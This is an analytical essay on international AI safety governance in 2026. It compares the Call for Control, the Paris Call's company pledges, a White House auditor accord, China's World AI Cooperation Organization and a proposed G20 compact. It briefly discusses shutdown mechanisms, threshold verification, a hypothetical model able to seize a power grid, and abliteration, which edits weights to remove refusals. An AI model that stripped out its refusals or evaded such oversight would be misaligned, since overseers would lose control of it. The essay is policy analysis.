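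As Hindustan Times noted, the endorsers also did not create an agency, set any of the thresholds or begin a testing regime. The growth from 21 to 32 endorsers in two months therefore shows wide political interest, but endorsing required very little of them. It is still useful to know that leaders as different as those of Kazakhstan, Ireland and the United Arab Emirates will endorse the idea of verification, because the declarations from the four AI summits did not include it.

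### What the nuclear agency could do that this one could not

Støre's model for the new institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency in December 1953, and it came into being more than three and a half years later, in July 1957, even with both the United States and the Soviet Union as founding members.

The agency publishes safety standards, which states may adopt. An AI institution could publish standards without the United States or China, and these would affect American and Chinese developers if the governments of large markets made them law.

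Nuclear verification is much harder to adapt to AI. Under a safeguards agreement, a state tells the International Atomic Energy Agency how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They know roughly what to look for, because the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that somebody might be able to make a bomb. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent threshold for AI, and a model's weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied.

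The nuclear agency has also missed activities that states did not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material was passing inspection. States responded in 1997 with a model for stronger agreements that let inspectors visit more places. An AI institution would face the same problem if a developer trained a model it had not declared.

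The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspection, and they keep their weapons programmes closed. An AI institution would instead have to concentrate on the two most powerful states, the United States and China. If it could inspect only countries such as Finland, Kenya and Singapore, it would find very little, however good its inspectors were.

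Bringing states together when a model crosses a threshold would also depend on someone reporting that it had. Suppose the threshold is the ability to take over an electricity company's network without human help, and a developer in California discovers during a private test that its new model can do this. If the United States has not joined the institution, no US official has to tell the institution. Its members might find out only when the developer releases the model or an employee comes forward.

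They could then meet, warn their electricity companies and perhaps keep the model out of their markets. Such an emergency meeting would be valuable, but it would not stop the developer from training the model further. An institution without the two leading powers could therefore do two of its three proposed jobs fairly well, but it could do the third, verification, mainly for models already on sale.

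### The Paris Call brings in companies

Emmanuel Macron tried a different approach to the missing governments by having AI companies sign. About fifty people, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president Brad Smith, took part in a meeting on 9 November, many by video (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The first official list, from the Prime Minister of Canada, names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. All of the states except France had been part of the Call for Control at its launch. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, whose leaders had also attended, were on the list by the next day. In a message to the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges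 Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The United States took part without signing the declaration. The UN and the OECD also sent representatives but did not sign, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Macron's office presented the declaration as the first to gather company commitments for a coordinated international response. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since 16 companies had made firmer promises on thresholds alongside the Seoul summit in 2024, although they did so in a separate text of their own.

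The promises vary a good deal in strength, and the exact wording in the Government of the Netherlands' copy matters.

| Who | What they promised | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | To disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No deadline or required form |
| Developers | To support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate" |
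| Developers | To build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| All signatories | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | No agreed definition of "non-sensitive" |
| All signatories | To share information and set up early warning systems | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
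| Governments | To offer whistleblowers secure channels without fear of retaliation | Concerns must be about systemic risks and rest on reasonable grounds |
| Governments | To clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders | They only "recognize the need" for this |

The shutdown promise is the most valuable because it applies to models that are still in training or that a company uses only internally. The EU's law does little to regulate such models, and the Seoul ministers left internal models out. But developers promised only to have an off switch and did not commit to using it at any particular point. The signatories set no common risk limit that would trigger a shutdown, and they gave no international authority the power to order one, as Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* observed. The text also has no deadlines or penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety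 group, said that it lacks teeth.

The promise mostly doesn't cover open-weight models, since a developer does not control the copies that other people run. The developers also "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but do not say what they would do about it.

The strictest sentence in the declaration may have the least effect where it matters most. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. For a French company, this includes the AI Act. For OpenAI or Anthropic at home, the competent authority is American, and the United States tests frontier models by agreement and has no compulsory standard. Those companies have promised strict compliance with rules that their own government has chosen not to write. (They must follow the AI Act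 in Europe anyway.)

Company signatures are also a poor substitute for a government's because the government can override them. It is unclear whether the Paris Call would have prevented the White House from delaying British testers' access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models, since its promise on outside evaluation applies only so far as it is consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Still, an evaluator in Paris or Tokyo can now cite a public promise when asking for access, and a company that refuses will be expected to explain why.

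### Why Britain signed this time

Britain's signature is a small piece of evidence that countries will join specific agreements, not only vague ones. When Britain refused to sign the February 2025 Paris summit statement, a spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The 2026 text that Britain did sign covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

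A new prime minister and the summer's incidents may explain the change just as well. But the case fits Gilligan's point that a more demanding agreement doesn't necessarily repel members, and it suggests that diplomats don't always have to remove content to gain a signature.

Other signatories were less interested in uniform rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The promised "common framework" may therefore end up as common test methods with different national rules, which is roughly what government testers have achieved so far.

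### The American preference for a company code

On 29 September, six weeks before the Paris meeting, President Trump signed a separate accord on auditors and outside experts with the heads of six companies. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to the Russian technology report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism.

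The US government has several reasons to prefer this form. Trump and his officials reject global governance of AI, and no foreign government is a party to the accord. The accord didn't need a vote in Congress, whereas a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The White House can also revise it whenever models or priorities change. Most importantly, the accord does not require the United States to restrain its developers in return for Chinese promises that US officials doubt they could check.

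The accord also covers more American frontier developers than the Paris Call. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord but had not signed the Paris Call by 10 November, while Microsoft had signed only the Paris Call. If the auditors prove independent and get full access, a domestic code could do more for safety than a declaration by thirty foreign governments.

The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it looks. A company that remembers how quickly the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June may hesitate before breaking a promise to the president. But only the US government can apply this pressure. It can choose to enforce an audit, favour one company over another, or do nothing, and countries such as Canada and Kenya have no say.

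Many researchers considered the accord inadequate. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for an international body to oversee advanced models. They also asked for models to be isolated from outside networks during tests, for independent supervision of those tests, and for a register of serious cybersecurity incidents that would eventually become public.

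The letter is more concrete than either the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Its central request needs no treaty, since a laboratory can disconnect a test environment from the internet immediately. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign, and described the recent incidents as engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential threat. His view also supports isolating the tests, because isolation is the standard remedy for that sort of engineering failure.

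The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the AI Act already provides enough protection. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had endorsed the search for a new international institution a few weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible if the institution is for countries outside the EU, but Europeans will argue for it less persuasively if they believe they do not need it.

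### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has built a coalition without the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries founded it in the same city a year later. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Iran, Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia and Laos.

Chinese officials proposed it with three broad aims: to deepen cooperation on innovation, to close the gap between countries in access to AI, and to coordinate rules and standards. These aims are much closer to the capacity-building resolution that China led at the UN in 2024 than to the Call for Control.

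It has 29 founders, slightly fewer than the Call for Control has backers, but its coverage is far higher because China is one of them. If its members ever adopted a serious testing standard, that standard could apply to Chinese developers. At present, the only other forums where that is possible are the UN, the G20 and the talks between Washington and Beijing.

The founders have shown little sign that they intend to. They have emphasised access, and China would probably have a strong influence over anything that restricted its own companies. Most of the other founders probably want training, equipment and cheap models, which a government can reasonably want without holding any view on frontier risk.

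| Grouping | Latest count | US government | Chinese government | Main contribution to frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 32 by late November 2026 | No | No | A proposal for an institution |
| Paris Call | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders on 23 November (dpa-AFX) | No | No | Company promises on disclosure and shutdown |
| White House accord | Six companies on 29 September | Yes | No | Promises of auditors and outside experts |
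| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries in July 2026 | No | Yes | A possible route to shared standards, so far unused |

### The case for middle powers acting together

A middle power is a state with enough money, expertise or diplomatic weight to influence events, but not enough to determine them alone. Canada's Mark Carney argued at Davos in January 2026 that such states should act together because great powers will otherwise decide for them. In AI safety, there are three fairly good reasons to agree with him.

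By 10 November, eight of the ten members of the international network of government testers had endorsed the Call for Control or the Paris Call, counting the Commission president's endorsement as the EU's. The United States and South Korea had endorsed neither. The eight can compare tests of released models, publish results and train other countries' evaluators without American or Chinese permission, as long as companies give them access.

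Countries that make an agreement without the United States or China can also have a text ready if either later decides to join. American policy on AI changed sharply after the 2024 election and could change again. A government that wants an agreement quickly, perhaps after a disaster, will find it easier to join one that already has definitions, reporting forms and staff.

Finally, a coalition can set conditions for access to its members' markets. Macron wants to require acceptance of the Paris principles, and even a more modest requirement would give developers a reason to meet a common standard.

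The landmine ban offers some encouragement for agreements without the major powers. In 1996, governments failed to agree on a ban in the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, where decisions require consensus. Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty, and they signed it in Ottawa fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but more than 160 states eventually did. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for decades.

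The landmine treaty has done worse under pressure. Russia used landmines on a large scale in Ukraine, and the United States sent some to Ukrainian forces in 2024. Estonia, Latvia and Finland then left the treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that a threatening neighbour had kept. All three signed the Call for Control within a year of leaving, so they have recent experience of how a coalition's restraint can fail when a dangerous rival has not joined.

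Landmines also differ from frontier models in a way that supports the sceptics. Most members of the Ottawa treaty had mines or could have bought them, so each new member gave something up and often had minefields to clear. Most members of an AI coalition have no frontier model to restrain, which makes them more like the members of the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and no warheads have been removed under it.

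### The case that coalitions split the field

The opposing worry is that each new grouping takes up officials' attention and makes a wider agreement less likely. A small foreign ministry may have one official who follows AI. In 2026 that person could have attended the New Delhi summit, the Geneva Dialogue, the founding of the Shanghai organisation, the Paris meeting and the Bridgetown summit, where Guterres called for another framework. A government can also endorse several texts and claim to have acted on AI safety without changing anything at home.

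Incompatible rules would do more lasting damage. If Chinese-led and Western standards developed separately, a developer in Jakarta might have to run two sets of tests, and the results of one would be of little use under the other. The two groups of countries could also fail to share warnings with each other, even though AI agents would operate across both.

So far, the Western texts have not split in this way. The Paris signatories aligned their work with the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, and gave the existing network of testers a role instead of creating a new one. By 10 November, five countries had backed both the Paris Call and the Call for Control, and 24 had backed at least one. Merging the two would be simple, since the Call for Control mostly proposes an institution and the Paris Call mostly describes what such an institution might do.

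The division between American-led and Chinese-led groups is more serious, though countries are less divided than the groups are. In November, nine countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, a Jiji Press report, described the declaration as drafted with China in mind. (UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* lists all the participants.) Five of the nine had also backed one of the two safety texts that Washington declined to sign. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had endorsed the Call for Control, and Britain and Japan had endorsed the Paris Call. Indonesia and Malaysia support the G7's code and helped found China's organisation.

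Countries that belong to two groups can carry ideas between them, which keeps some channels open. This overlap also limits what any group can demand. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, for example, want American chips and are unlikely to support a measure that would make the United States withhold them.

Middle powers are also divided about their own aims. Four days after the Paris Call, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit devoted to AI and discussed both its risks and how to adopt it faster. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reported that von der Leyen spoke of at least €500 billion for European technological sovereignty. In early December, Macron announced projects by eight large companies and said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).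 Global News noted that Canada's government is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, and that both signed the Paris Call.

If these investments succeed, the coalition's members will host more frontier development, so its coverage will rise. They will also have more to lose from strict rules. Governments find it easier to call for restraint before they have leading AI companies of their own, so I suspect a second Paris Call would be harder to write than the first.

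### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to raise AI safety at the G20, which includes both the United States and China. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the group to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham had already offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to the governments at the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews.

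In May 2019, OECD members and a few other countries adopted a set of AI principles. The following month the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. Britain could try to get the G20 to take up the Paris Call in the same way. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the United States had backed the OECD text from the start and the principles were not binding.

Each of Burnham's subjects has at least weak support in both Washington and Beijing. Xi Jinping has called for human control, and the US Treasury Secretary says the two leaders agreed on it for military decisions. The two governments have promised each other a channel for incidents. American companies have accepted the idea of outside auditors, and no government opposes beneficial use. A short text on these subjects looks achievable.

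Independent checks will be the hardest part. The United States may accept auditors chosen by American companies, and China may accept Chinese ones, but neither is likely to welcome the other's. Since the G20 works by consensus, Britain may have to settle for wording that lets each country decide what "independent" means. It could go ahead without a reluctant power, as the other members did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration that the United States had boycotted. But the compact would then lose the main advantage of the G20 and become another agreement among a coalition.

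Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense, because a British law that conflicted with the compact would soon need changing. But waiting for twenty other governments may take a long time, and Parliament could regulate Google DeepMind, which is already in London, without anyone else's consent.
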